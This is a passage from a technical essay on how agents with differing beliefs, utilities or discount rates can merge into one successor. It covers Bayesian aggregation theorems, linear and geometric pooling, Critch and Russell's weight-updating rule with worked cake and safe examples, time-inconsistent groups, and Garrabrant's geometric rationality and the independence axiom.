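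For two founders, the variety condition means only that their beliefs differ and that neither utility function is a rescaled or reversed version of the other. Some compromises remain possible in larger groups whose members are less varied.

The proof is short in the version that Mongin, in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, gives for a setting that includes lotteries with known odds. Let p₁ and p₂ be the founders' probabilities for some state of the world, such as "the combination is 4–7–1", and let p₀ be the successor's. Let u₁, u₂ and u₀ be their utilities, with the zero of each scale at the same outcome. The Pareto condition makes the successor's expected utility a weighted sum of the founders' expected utilities, with weights a₁ and a₂. There are then three steps:

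- If we change only what happens in that one state, we get p₀u₀ = a₁p₁u₁ + a₂p₂u₂.
- If we compare outcomes that are certain, we get u₀ = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂.
- Multiplying the second equation by p₀ and subtracting the first gives a₁(p₀ − p₁)u₁ + a₂(p₀ − p₂)u₂ = 0.

The last equation must hold for every outcome. Since neither utility function is a rescaled version of the other, the coefficients of u₁ and u₂ must both be zero. If both founders have some weight, then p₀ equals both p₁ and p₂ in every state, so founders with different beliefs cannot both have weight.

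The equations also show two cases in which there is no problem. If the founders have the same beliefs, the successor adopts them and Harsanyi's theorem applies. If they have the same utility function, p₀ is a weighted average of p₁ and p₂, which is why averaged priors work well for founders with a common goal.

*The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* also considers letting the value of an outcome depend on the state of the world, as the value of an umbrella depends on the weather. With no limits on this dependence, the paradox disappears, because a weighted sum of the founders' expected utilities is then an acceptable goal. But we can no longer tell from the successor's choices what it believes, because it would make the same choices if we halved its probability for some state and doubled its utilities there. Theorists have proposed further axioms to determine the probabilities, but these bring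 back much of the difficulty. *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities* (1991), by Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, found that two agents can then reach a compromise only under very restrictive conditions.

### Agreement for incompatible reasons

Philippe Mongin argued in 1997 that a group need not do what all its members prefer when they have conflicting reasons. The argument appeared in print in Mongin (2015), *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*. Suppose an international organisation offers to build a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a rich, modern neighbour. Some people in the poor country want the old way of life to disappear, and expect the bridge to bring in enough foreign goods and people to end it. The rest love the old way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little extra convenience. Everybody wants the bridge, but Mongin thinks the organisation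 should give this agreement no weight, because at least one group is wrong about what will happen and the agreement doesn't show which.

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives a starker example. Two gentlemen may fight a duel, and each assigns utility 1 to winning, 0 to not fighting and −5 to losing. Each thinks he has an 85% chance of winning, so he expects 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.10 and prefers to fight. But their average utility from a duel is −2 whoever wins, so it is a bad idea whatever the odds. The safe has the same structure. Each founder likes the plan of two tries because each expects to get the contents, and they cannot both be right.

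Gilboa and colleagues therefore apply the Pareto condition only to options whose odds all members agree on. If all members are indifferent between two such options, the group must be too. They proved that a rational group satisfies this condition exactly when its utility function is a linear combination of the members' utility functions and its probabilities are a linear combination of the members' probabilities. Averages with positive weights are one kind of linear combination.

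The proof of the result on beliefs starts with an event to which every member gives probability 1/2. Each member is indifferent between receiving X if the event happens and Y if it doesn't, and receiving the reverse. The group must be indifferent too, so it also gives the event probability 1/2. Together with the assumption that events can be split into ever smaller ones, this implies that the group's probability for any event is a linear function of the members' probabilities. The result on utilities follows from Harsanyi's theorem, because people who agree on the odds satisfy its assumptions.

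Because the founders disagree about the odds of both tries, the restricted condition permits a successor that averages the priors and leaves the safe shut. But Dai's founders refuse this successor. Weakening the Pareto condition removes the contradiction in the theorems but gives the founders no reason to merge.

### Averages and products

Averaging probabilities, called linear pooling, has another weakness. Dietrich (2021) points out in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* that a group that pools this way does not respond to new information as a rational agent would. The main alternative is geometric pooling. For two founders with equal influence, we multiply their probabilities for each state, take the square root, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

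Suppose only three combinations are possible, A, B and C, and both founders then learn that C is wrong. The table gives each founder's beliefs before the news and their probability for A after it.

| | A | B | C | A after the news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One founder | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Other founder | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Linear pool | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.54 or 0.70 |
| Geometric pool | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.75 |

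If the founders pool linearly before the news, the successor updates to 0.27/(0.27 + 0.23) = 0.54. If they hear the news first and then average their beliefs, it starts with (0.90 + 0.50)/2 = 0.70. A dollar is worth spending only when the chance of success is above 2/3, so the successor tries A only if the founders merge after the news. A founder that foresees this may try to hurry or delay the merger. With geometric pooling, the successor's belief after the news is 0.75 in either order.

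Dietrich proved that only linear-geometric rules, which combine utilities by a weighted sum and probabilities by a weighted geometric mean, meet the following conditions. The rule must turn the members' preferences into the preferences of an expected utility maximiser. The group must update by Bayes' rule when everybody learns the same thing, and small changes in the members' preferences must never make the group's preferences jump. When the members have identical beliefs about everything, the group must also be indifferent between any two options if all the members are. The result assumes that there are at least three states, that the members always agree that at least one of them is possible, and, for simplicity here, that the members' utilities stay fixed.

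The proof works with ratios of probabilities. Learning that C is wrong doesn't change how many times more likely A is than B, so the group's ratio for A and B must depend only on the members' ratios for A and B. The ratio of A to C is also the ratio of A to B times the ratio of B to C, and this must hold for the group's ratios too. The only continuous functions that meet these conditions raise each member's ratio to some power and multiply the results. The powers must add up to 1, or the group's beliefs could differ from the members' even when all the members agree.

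Dietrich's Pareto condition is even weaker than that of Gilboa and colleagues, because people can agree on the odds for conflicting reasons too. Suppose everybody thinks Brexit will harm the British economy. Some think so because they believe the government's advisers said it would and were telling the truth, while others believe the advisers denied it and were mistaken.

The failure to update matters most for an arbiter that keeps consulting its founders and pools their beliefs again each time. In a full merger, the founders pool their beliefs once and the successor can update consistently from then on, although its beliefs still depend on when the merger happens.

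Geometric pooling has drawbacks too. Its results can depend on how finely we describe the possibilities. If we treat "A or B" as a single state in the table, the geometric pool gives C a probability of 0.50 instead of 0.53, while the linear pool gives it 0.50 in both cases. Geometric pooling also gives probability zero to anything that either founder rules out. In Dai's example, each founder is certain that the other's guess is wrong, so a geometric successor would be certain that both guesses are wrong. Even if each founder gave the other's guess one chance in a thousand, and they agreed about all other combinations, the successor would give each guess a probability of only about 0.19.

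There may be no good formula for combining beliefs that uses only the members' probabilities. Mongin gives an example with an urn in which, say, 1% of the balls are white and the rest are black. Two people each draw a ball, look at it and put it back, without seeing the other's. Each then reports the probability that the number of white balls drawn is even. Someone who drew a white ball reports 0.01, because the number is even only if the other ball was also white. If both report 0.01, linear and geometric pooling both give 0.01. But the two reports show that both balls were white, so the number is certainly even. *Bayesian social aggregation, almost-objective uncertainty* (2022) treats a group's beliefs as an epistemic problem and its goal as an ethical one, and says there is no reason why one theorem should solve both.

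### Is the refusal reasonable?

Mongin's objection concerns an outside observer who decides on behalf of others and can reasonably ignore an agreement that rests on contradictory beliefs. A founder decides only for itself and can veto the merger. By its own beliefs, it would give up 2.7 utils for 2, and the other founder's incompatible reasons for refusing don't make the offer any better. A successor with one founder's beliefs would not satisfy both either. It would try that founder's guess and save the other's dollar, so the other founder would again get 2 utils where it expected 2.7.

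The refusal looks wasteful to an outsider because the founders will spend two dollars, worth 4 utils in total, on contents worth 3 utils or possibly nothing. If we count their utils equally, they are certain to lose at least 1 util between them. Each founder accepts this calculation but expects the other to bear the whole loss.

The refusal is therefore only as reasonable as the founders' confidence in their guesses. If the guesses came from different evidence, the founders should share that evidence before deciding. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two agents start from the same prior and their updated probabilities for an event are common knowledge between them, those probabilities must be equal. Dai rules out this remedy by stipulating that the founders' priors differ.

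In Savage's theory, rational agents may reasonably hold different beliefs. *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, an earlier version of the 2022 paper, calls this a central tenet of the theory. It adds that objective probabilities may not exist for one-off events, such as a hypothetical war in 2060.

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a stricter standard, which he called pre-rationality. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* explains that, under this standard, an agent should treat the way it was created as evidence. If a founder were to start out not knowing which prior its programmer would give it, and then learned which one the programmer had chosen, its updated beliefs should be exactly that prior.

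A founder in Dai's example would meet this standard only if its programmer's choice of prior were evidence about the alien lock. If the programmer chose between the two priors by tossing a coin, it is hard to see how the choice could be evidence. A founder that accepted this would have no reason to favour its own guess over the other founder's. It would give each guess a probability of at most 0.5, keep its dollar, and lose nothing by merging into a successor that did the same.

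Founders that stay confident can still try the lock first and merge the day after. They lose little by waiting, because trying the lock will soon settle the question, but other disagreements may last for centuries. Founders that want to merge before such a disagreement is settled need a successor that keeps both sets of beliefs instead of blending them into one.

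## The cake of unknown colour: settling bets

Critch and Russell use the example of a cake to introduce a successor that keeps both founders' beliefs. Alice and Bob own a robot that will soon receive a cake, which it can give whole to either of them or cut in half for them to share. Each gets a utility of 0 from no cake, 20 from half and 30 from a whole cake. Neither cares about the colour, but Alice is 90% sure the cake is red and Bob is 90% sure it is green.

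If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each founder gets 20. Suppose it instead gives the cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, and so does Bob. Both prefer this plan, which is a bet on the colour with the cake as the stake.

The two founders' utilities add up to 40 if the robot cuts the cake and only 30 if one founder gets all of it. But each founder expects the other to bear the loss, as in the duel.

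### Why fixed weights fail

Suppose the robot looks at the cake and then maximises a weighted sum of the founders' utilities, with a fixed weight r on Alice and 1 − r on Bob. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 30r, cutting it scores 20, and giving Bob the whole cake scores 30(1 − r). The colour doesn't affect these scores, so it can change the robot's choice only when two of them are equal.

| Weight on Alice | What the robot does | Alice expects | Bob expects |
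|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Gives Bob the cake | 0 | 30 |
| Exactly 1/3 | Cuts it or gives it to Bob | At most 20 | 20 to 30 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Cuts it | 20 | 20 |
| Exactly 2/3 | Cuts it or gives it to Alice | 20 to 30 | At most 20 |
| Above 2/3 | Gives Alice the cake | 30 | 0 |

At a weight of exactly 1/3, the robot could use the colour to break the tie. For example, it might cut a red cake in half and give Bob all of a green one. Alice would then expect 0.9 × 20 = 18 and Bob would expect 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 30 = 29. But Alice never gets more than half the cake, so she cannot expect more than 20 however the robot breaks the tie. The same is true of Bob at a weight of 2/3. Every fixed weight therefore leaves at least one founder expecting 20 or less, while the bet gives both an expected 27.

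### Weights that follow the evidence

The robot can carry out the bet if, when it sees the cake, it multiplies each founder's weight by the probability that founder gave to the cake's colour. If the weights start at 0.5 each and the cake is red, Alice's becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The robot then rescales them to add up to 1, which gives 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 27, cutting it scores 20 and giving it to Bob scores 3, so Alice gets the cake. If the cake is green, the weights are reversed and Bob gets it.

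Any starting weight on Alice between 2/11 and 9/11 leads to the same bet. If her weight starts at 0.1, a red cake raises it only to 0.5, and the robot cuts the cake. The disagreement also has to be large enough. If each founder were only 60% sure of the colour, a red cake would move equal weights to 0.6 and 0.4, and the robot would cut the cake whatever its colour. Both founders would want this, because each would expect only 0.6 × 30 = 18 from betting the whole cake.

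Critch and Russell's control theorem extends the rule to any finite series of decisions. Suppose the successor has taken actions a and made observations o, and is considering a further action x. It chooses the x that maximises

w₁ · P₁(o | a) · E₁[U₁ | o, a, x] + w₂ · P₂(o | a) · E₂[U₂ | o, a, x]

Here w₁ is the first founder's starting weight. P₁(o | a) is the probability that this founder's prior gives to the observations o if the successor takes the actions a, so a founder gets no credit for predicting the successor's own choices. E₁[U₁ | o, a, x] is the first founder's expected utility, under its updated beliefs, if the successor now does x and then follows the rest of its plan. The symbols with a 2 mean the same for the other founder.

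The successor uses each founder's own beliefs to judge how good an action is for that founder, and it shifts weight towards the founder whose prior better predicted what it has seen. Every Pareto-optimal plan follows this rule for some starting weights, and every plan that follows it with positive weights is Pareto-optimal.

The proof turns the founders' problem into a problem for a single agent:

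1. Every Pareto-optimal plan maximises w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂] for some weights. The geometric argument from the paperclip case still works when each founder calculates its expected utility from its own beliefs.
2. Imagine a game that starts with a hidden coin toss. With probability w₁, the world works as the first founder believes and the player's payoff is U₁. With probability w₂, it works as the second founder believes and the payoff is U₂. A player who never sees the coin expects exactly w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂] from any plan, so the best plan for the player is also the best plan for the successor.
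3. By Bellman's principle of optimality, the best plan for a single player remains the best after every history that can occur. The player can therefore choose each action by its expected payoff, given what has happened so far.
4. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the coin chose the first founder's world is now proportional to w₁P₁(o | a), and likewise for the second. Averaging the two founders' expected utilities with these probabilities gives the formula, up to a factor that is the same for every action.

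If the founders have the same beliefs, P₁ and P₂ are always equal, so the ratio of the weights never changes. Harsanyi's fixed weighted sum is therefore a special case.

The theorem first appeared in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017). "Negotiable reinforcement learning" is Critch's name for building an agent that serves several parties in this way. Filan (2020), introducing an interview with Critch, described the result as favouring the preferences of whoever had more accurate beliefs. That is roughly right in the long run, but after a single observation, the founder who gains weight may just have been lucky. A founder who thinks red and green equally likely loses weight to Alice whenever a cake is red, even if half of all cakes are green. Over many observations, small differences in accuracy add up. If 60 of 100 cakes are red, the weight of a founder who gave red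 a 60% chance each time grows by a factor of about 7.5 relative to that of a founder who gave it 50%.

### Opening the safe

The same rule makes merging attractive to the founders in Dai's safe example, if the founder whose guess works keeps the contents. A successor with a single blended prior left the safe shut. A successor that uses each founder's own beliefs values each try at 2.7 utils for the founder who made the guess, compared with 2 for the dollar. It therefore tries both guesses, and neither founder loses anything by merging.

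They can do better still if the successor tries the guesses one at a time. Suppose it starts with the first founder's guess. If the safe opens, the second founder loses all its weight, because it had assigned this result zero probability. The first founder then gets the contents and the unspent dollar, worth 3 + 2 = 5 utils. If the safe stays shut, the successor spends the other dollar on the second founder's guess.

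The first founder expects 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 utils from this plan. The second is certain that the first try will fail, so it still expects 2.7. If a fair coin decides whose guess comes first, each founder expects 3.6 utils, compared with 2.7 on its own, so both now want to merge.

Under this rule, a founder that gives probability zero to something that then happens loses its influence for good. Even if the second founder had given the first guess one chance in a thousand, equal starting weights would have shifted to 900 to 1 against it once that guess opened the safe.

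### Is this successor rational?

Both founders of the safe can accept the bet-settling successor, so we can ask whether it is irrational, as we would expect from Dai's argument.

The joint successor behaves like one Bayesian agent that is unsure whose world it is in and whose utility function depends on the answer. When it compares plans, it satisfies all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, including independence, because it maximises the expected payoff of the hidden-coin game. It also has no reason to abandon its plan later, so it is rational by this standard.

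The robot has no single set of probabilities that explains all its choices. It treats red as 90% likely when a bet pays Alice in extra cake, and as 10% likely when the same bet pays Bob. The probability of red in the hidden-coin game is 50%, but the robot doesn't use that figure for either bet. An agent that satisfies Savage's stricter axioms has one probability for red, and the value it places on a prize doesn't depend on the colour of the cake. So Dai is right about the safe if "rational" means having one prior and one utility function that doesn't depend on whose beliefs are true.

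The robot also wants information that neither founder would want alone. Alice would not give up any utility to learn the colour of a cake that was already hers. But the robot would give up as much as 7 utils from each founder to learn the colour, because without knowing it, the robot can only cut the cake.

Critch considered a literal reading of the hidden coin, in which the successor believes that either the world works as Alice thinks and her goals are right, or it works as Bob thinks and his are. He called this reading unnatural because it ties a question of fact to a question of value, which Alice and Bob keep separate. He added that it might still describe some people whose minds are a compromise among several outlooks. For them, a shift of weight between outlooks could feel like discovering the answer to a moral question.

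### A robot on a frozen lake

*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) tested the rule in a small simulated world. This was a version of FrozenLake, a standard exercise in which a robot crosses a grid one square at a time, with a second goal added. The first founder wanted the robot to reach goal 1 and believed every move would work. The second wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed the ice was slippery, so each move had a 0.2 chance of taking the robot to the wrong neighbouring square.

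The researchers computed the robot's plan in advance with an approximate method, using 331 sample beliefs, and then ran it in each founder's version of the world. Without slippery ice, the robot first headed for goal 2. Each successful move multiplied the ratio of the second founder's weight to the first's by 0.8. After eight successful moves in a row, the ratio had fallen to about 17% of its original value, and the robot turned towards goal 1. On slippery ice, the robot's first move failed. The first founder had thought this impossible, so it lost all its weight at once and the robot went to goal 2.

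Desai and colleagues also estimated the reward the losing founder would expect at each position, by running 100 simulations from there under that founder's beliefs. In the world without slips, the second founder would have expected a high reward until the robot turned, and much less afterwards. They warned that a founder in this situation might be tempted to end the cooperation.

These runs are a small demonstration that a program can follow the rule. The researchers wrote the founders' beliefs and goals into the program, and no founder had to negotiate or report anything. Two reviewers for NeurIPS, the conference that published the work, asked how to define the parties' beliefs in practice.

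### Founders who differ in patience

Founders can agree about every fact and still disagree about how much the future matters. A founder with a discount factor of 0.9 values a util in the next period at 0.9 utils now, and a util two periods away at 0.81.

Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives an example about work and play, which we can treat as the goals of two founders. In each period, the successor either works or plays. The play founder gets 0.5 utils whenever it plays and has a discount factor of 0.5. The work founder gets 0.3 utils whenever it works and has a discount factor of 0.9. With equal weights, four possible plans have these values:

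| Plan | Play founder | Work founder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The successor therefore plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. If it gives the founders equal weights again tomorrow, it faces the same table and plays again. It keeps putting off work and ends up with the worst of the four plans.

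The successor can avoid this by multiplying each founder's weight by that founder's discount factor after every period. Tomorrow the weights will be 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working from then on will be worth 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.70, and playing for one more period before working will be worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.70 = 2.68, so the successor will start work as planned. After three periods, the weights will be 0.9³ = 0.729 for the patient founder and 0.5³ = 0.125 for the impatient one, which gives the patient founder about 85% of the total.

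This works for the same reason as a bet. Alice gives up influence in the case where the cake is green, which she thinks is unlikely, and the impatient founder gives up influence over later periods, which it cares little about. But Alice and Bob each expect to win their bet, while both founders know from the start that weight will move to the patient one.

Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, also compare discount factors to probabilities, with periods in place of possible states of the world. In one of their examples, Constantine has a discount factor of 0.5, Patience has one of 0.8, and they choose whatever gives them the larger total utility. They prefer 10 utils each today to 15 each tomorrow, because 10 + 10 = 20 is more than 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5. If both options are moved back by a day, the totals are 13 and 13.35, so they prefer to wait, but they will change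 their minds when the day comes.

The published version, *Collective dynamic choice* (2015), shows more generally that if people differ in patience, every Pareto-efficient way of combining their utility functions is either dictatorial or time-inconsistent. A compromise discount factor doesn't avoid this. Suppose one member cares only about the first period, another values all periods equally, and the group uses a discount factor of 0.5. A change that adds 1 util in the first period, takes away 6 in the second and adds 6 in the third is worth 1 util to each member. The group values it at 1 − 3 + 1.5 = −0.5, so it rejects a change that both members want.

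The result depends on what "time-inconsistent" means. Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, point out that Jackson and Yariv assume the group ranks future plans in the same way at every date. A group that doesn't do this can still carry out the plans it makes. If the group maximises a weighted sum, it stays consistent exactly when each member's weight shrinks in proportion to that member's discount factor, as in the work and play example. The group's plan therefore becomes inconsistent when it gives influence to members with different discount factors and resets their weights as time passes.

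Millner and Heal illustrate the choice with twins who inherit a fortune at 60. A planner gives each of them half. Ada spends hers quickly and Bertha saves. If the planner returns ten years later and applies equal weights again, Bertha has to give Ada some of her savings. A planner who updates the weights lets Bertha keep her savings. Most people would probably side with the second planner, and the twins could hardly rely on the first.

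Jackson and Yariv also ran laboratory experiments in which people chose on behalf of others with different discount factors. Three quarters of the choosers showed a bias towards the present, and fewer than 2% were time-consistent by the researchers' definition. These results are weaker evidence than they seem because, as Millner and Heal observe of such experiments, the subjects never had to return to an earlier decision, so we do not know whether they would have kept to their own plans.

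Later work has found the same problem in companies and families. *Equilibrium singular dividend control under ambiguity aggregation of heterogeneous discount rates* (2026) studies a planner who sets dividends for shareholders with different discount rates, and notes that even a plain weighted average makes the planner time-inconsistent. In Hertzberg's model (*Time-Consistent Individuals, Time-Inconsistent Households*, 2026), household members share their wealth but care less about one another than about themselves. The household saves too little, although every member is time-consistent.

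Updating the weights has a drawback when the founders live on and change their minds, because the successor keeps serving the preferences they had at the start. Pitis suggests letting the original weights fade gradually. In a version of the work and play example, tastes shift over ten periods from constant play to occasional play. A successor that mixed 5% of current weights into the old ones each period gave the original founders 3.163 utils out of a possible 3.200 and eventually adopted the new pattern. The founders lose very little because the distant future adds so little to their totals.

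### Beliefs the founders hide or share

Critch and Russell assume that the founders know each other's priors, that each knows the other knows this, and so on, and that neither wants to change its beliefs in response. This is a strong assumption. If Bob is eager to bet on green, Alice should wonder whether he has seen the cake. If he has, his confidence is evidence that the cake is green, and the bet is a bad deal for her.

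Critch lists this as an open problem. A founder that knows the other has useful information might accept a smaller starting weight in exchange for it, but Critch had no general procedure for such a trade. Pitis argues that founders should try to bring their beliefs together first, because settling bets gives a poor result for the group when the successor knows more than they do. If the robot already knows the colour and can convince both founders, they have nothing left to bet on. With equal weights, the robot will cut the cake, which gives them 40 utils in total instead of 30.

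Founders may also lie about their beliefs. Suppose they have fixed equal starting weights and Bob is 90% sure of green as before, but Alice is only 60% sure of red. If she says so, a green cake lowers her weight to 0.31, just below 1/3, so Bob gets the whole cake. She expects 0.6 × 30 = 18. If she instead claims to be 50% sure, a green cake leaves her with a weight of 0.36 and the robot cuts it, while a red one still goes entirely to her. By her true beliefs, she now expects 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 20 = 26. Bob's expectation falls from 27 to 18. Since a founder can gain by misreporting, the rule is not incentive-compatible.

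Other kinds of bet can reward honesty. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) studies language models that stake different amounts on their predictions. Each model earns more when its prediction scores better than a benchmark that depends on what the others do. In equilibrium, each model reports its true probabilities and stakes more when its expected lead over the benchmark is larger. It can do this without information about the others' beliefs. Founders, however, are betting for control over the successor's later decisions rather than for a score, and a false report can change those decisions as well as the size of the bet.

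### When the loser wants to renegotiate

Before the robot sees the cake, Bob expects 27 utils. If the cake is red, he gets nothing, and he would now prefer to cut the cake. He is in much the same position as the staple founder after losing a coin toss. Critch and Russell accept that their rule helps only if the parties remain willing to honour the contract after it has settled their bets.

The founders could agree in advance on a minimum for the loser's weight. But if the minimum changes what the successor does, the plan will usually stop being Pareto-optimal by their original beliefs. In the cake example, a minimum of 0.4 would make the robot cut every cake and reduce each founder's expected utility from 27 to 20. They may still accept this if the alternative is a bet that the loser will refuse to honour.

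A founder that survives the merger can also cheat before the bet is settled. The weights depend on what the successor observes, so Bob could paint the cake green or tamper with the robot's camera. Critch and Russell's model leaves this out because its founders stop acting once the successor is running. Founders give up the means to interfere in a full merger, but if they survive, the successor has to protect its evidence from both of them.

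## The couple choosing a city: fairness and independence

The successor that settles bets addresses the case where founders disagree about facts. Even founders who agree on every probability may want a successor that violates the independence axiom. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher on the theory of agents, argued in 2022 that this can be reasonable.

In his example, a married couple, again called Alice and Bob, are choosing a city to live in for the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so with only these options, they choose Boston. Then Bob hears of a job in California and has an 80% chance of getting an offer next week. California would be much better for Bob than either city, and about as good as Boston for Alice. If the offer comes, they will move there. If it doesn't, they now plan to move to Atlanta, because the 80% chance of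 California already benefits Bob so much.

Garrabrant gives no figures, so these utilities are made up for illustration:

| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Bob | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

### The geometric rule

One rule produces both decisions. The couple works out each person's expected utility from each plan, multiplies the two numbers and chooses the plan with the largest product. Garrabrant calls an agent that ranks plans this way geometrically rational, because the square root of the product is the geometric mean of the two numbers. In the general definition, the agent has several utility functions, each with a share of influence, and the shares add up to 1. The agent raises each expected utility to the power of that function's share and multiplies the results. An ordinary expected utility maximiser is the special case in which one utility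 function has all the influence.

| Plan | Alice expects | Bob expects | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Boston | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| One-third chance of Atlanta, otherwise Boston | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 0.36 | 0.84 | 0.3024 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |

The couple prefers Boston to Atlanta in a direct choice, but prefers Atlanta as the fallback when there is an 80% chance of California. With these utilities, the preference reverses once the chance of California exceeds 12.5%.

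This violates the independence axiom. The last two plans are Atlanta and Boston, each mixed with the same chance of a third outcome, so the couple should rank them as it ranks the two cities. Preferring the third plan also violates the axiom, since a lottery between Atlanta and Boston should never be better than both. No weighted sum of utilities gives the couple's choices, because such a sum favours Atlanta if Alice has more than half the weight and Boston if she has less, whatever the chance of California.

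The geometric rule violates independence because it averages over the possibilities before multiplying. An agent that multiplied first would treat the product of Alice's and Bob's utilities as the utility of each city, and it would satisfy independence. It would score the two plans with California at 0.264 and 0.270, and so keep Boston as the fallback.

Multiplying all of Alice's utilities by 10 doesn't change which option the geometric rule picks, but moving the zero of her scale can. If we subtract 0.2 from each of her utilities, Atlanta scores 0.08 and Boston 0.05, so Atlanta wins the direct choice. Nash's bargaining solution uses the same product, with each party's utility at the disagreement point set to zero.

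### Paying twice for nothing

The usual argument for independence is the money pump, a scheme by which a trader can take money from an agent that violates independence. Suppose the couple's fallback is Boston. A trader offers to change it to Atlanta for a penny, and the couple accepts. If the job offer doesn't come, only Atlanta and Boston are left. The couple compares them directly, prefers Boston and pays a second penny to change back. It has lost one penny if the offer came and two if it didn't, and it lives where it would have lived without the trades.

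The 2026 essay *On The Independence Axiom*, which argues for abandoning the axiom, takes the best version of this argument from a result Peter Hammond published in 1988. Hammond proved that an agent must satisfy independence if it carries out its plans and its choice at each point depends only on what is still possible. The couple that pays twice does not carry out its plans. A couple that carried out its plans, but whose choices depended on more than what is still possible, would refuse the second trade, so it could violate independence without losing money in this way.

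Garrabrant's couple is like this. When the offer doesn't come, they go to Atlanta willingly, because the plan served Bob very well in the possible worlds where it did. Garrabrant applies the same reasoning even if they made no plan. If the funding disappears overnight after they have decided on California, they can work out that they would have chosen Atlanta as the fallback had they thought about it in advance, and go there.

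In 1990 the philosopher Edward McClennen named this policy resolute choice. The main alternative is for an agent to predict its own later choices and plan around them. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that a simple money pump fails against an agent with this foresight. A couple that knew it would switch back to Boston would refuse to pay the first penny, but would then have Boston as its fallback, which scores 0.27 instead of 0.3024. It would therefore pay a lawyer a penny to bind it to Atlanta, while a resolute couple would get the same plan for free. Elliott Thornley raised the general point in a comment on the 2026 essay, and its author accepted that foresight alone does not protect an agent from paying for what it could have had for free.

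Thornley also cited a dilemma that the philosopher Johan Gustafsson poses for resolute agents. When it is time to carry out the plan, either the agent acts against its current preferences, or it has changed its preferences and the original ones remain undefended. The essay's author replied that a resolute agent's preferences were always about the whole plan, so they never change. That reply applies to the couple if its preference for Boston held only when California had never been possible.

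Two founders can avoid much of this difficulty because they choose the successor's entire policy before they switch it on, so they can build one with no incentive to reconsider. A human couple has to resist the temptation to reconsider. Bob would still be happier in Boston after losing the job, as one of Garrabrant's readers objected, and his promise to Alice only gives him a reason not to go.

Garrabrant thinks the arguments for expected utility share a hidden assumption, that an agent stops caring about possible worlds once it learns they are not its own. Updateless decision theory (UDT) drops this assumption. A UDT agent chooses a complete policy using its original probabilities and keeps to it whatever it learns. Dai developed the theory in 2009, partly because he doubted whether independence holds for an agent that doesn't know which of several copies of itself it is. In his first account,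 the agent still maximised expected utility when it was uncertain about mathematics, but this was a stopgap, and he considers that problem still open.

An agent can keep to a policy without violating independence, though. It can rank complete policies by a weighted sum, which satisfies independence, and then keep to the best one. Resolute choice therefore gives founders no reason to want a violation of independence, even though it makes one safe.

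### Diamond's objection to Harsanyi

One possible reason is fairness. Diamond (1967) used it against Harsanyi's theorem in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*. In the version of his example in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992), a government must give an indivisible good to one of two identical people. It can give it to the first person or toss a fair coin. If the two people matter equally, independence implies that these policies are equally good, since exactly one person gets the good either way. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives the second person a "fair shake".

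Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, give a medical version in which two patients have equal claims to one kidney. They trace the conflict to a principle even more basic than independence, which says that two plans are equally good if they lead to equally good outcomes however the uncertainty turns out. If a coin toss decides who gets the kidney, one patient gets it and the other doesn't, and either result is just as good as the result of choosing a patient directly. Anyone who thinks the coin toss is better must therefore reject the principle or show that the description of the outcomes leaves something out.

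A lottery can also guard against partiality. After a shipwreck in 1841, a sailor named Holmes helped to throw passengers out of an overloaded longboat without drawing lots. The judge at his trial said that lots were the fairest method and the only guard against partiality. Founders who don't trust each other's judgement could value a coin toss for that protection even if they didn't care about fairness.

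A critic may ask why one toss should be enough. If it was wrong to give the good directly to the first person before the toss, it seems equally wrong after that person wins the toss. By that reasoning, the government should toss again each time and would never hand over the good. Harsanyi replied to Diamond in 1975 that a natural lottery has already taken place, because accidents of birth and personal history decide who is in a position to receive a good. He saw no reason why a bureaucrat's lottery should be fairer than the natural one.

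Epstein and Segal reply that a group can remember the chances its members have had. Suppose a group of two people has one indivisible unit of health and two units of money to share. Health is worth 10 utils to whoever gets it. One unit of money is worth 2 utils to either person and two units are worth 3. If the group maximises the product of expected utilities, its best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money.

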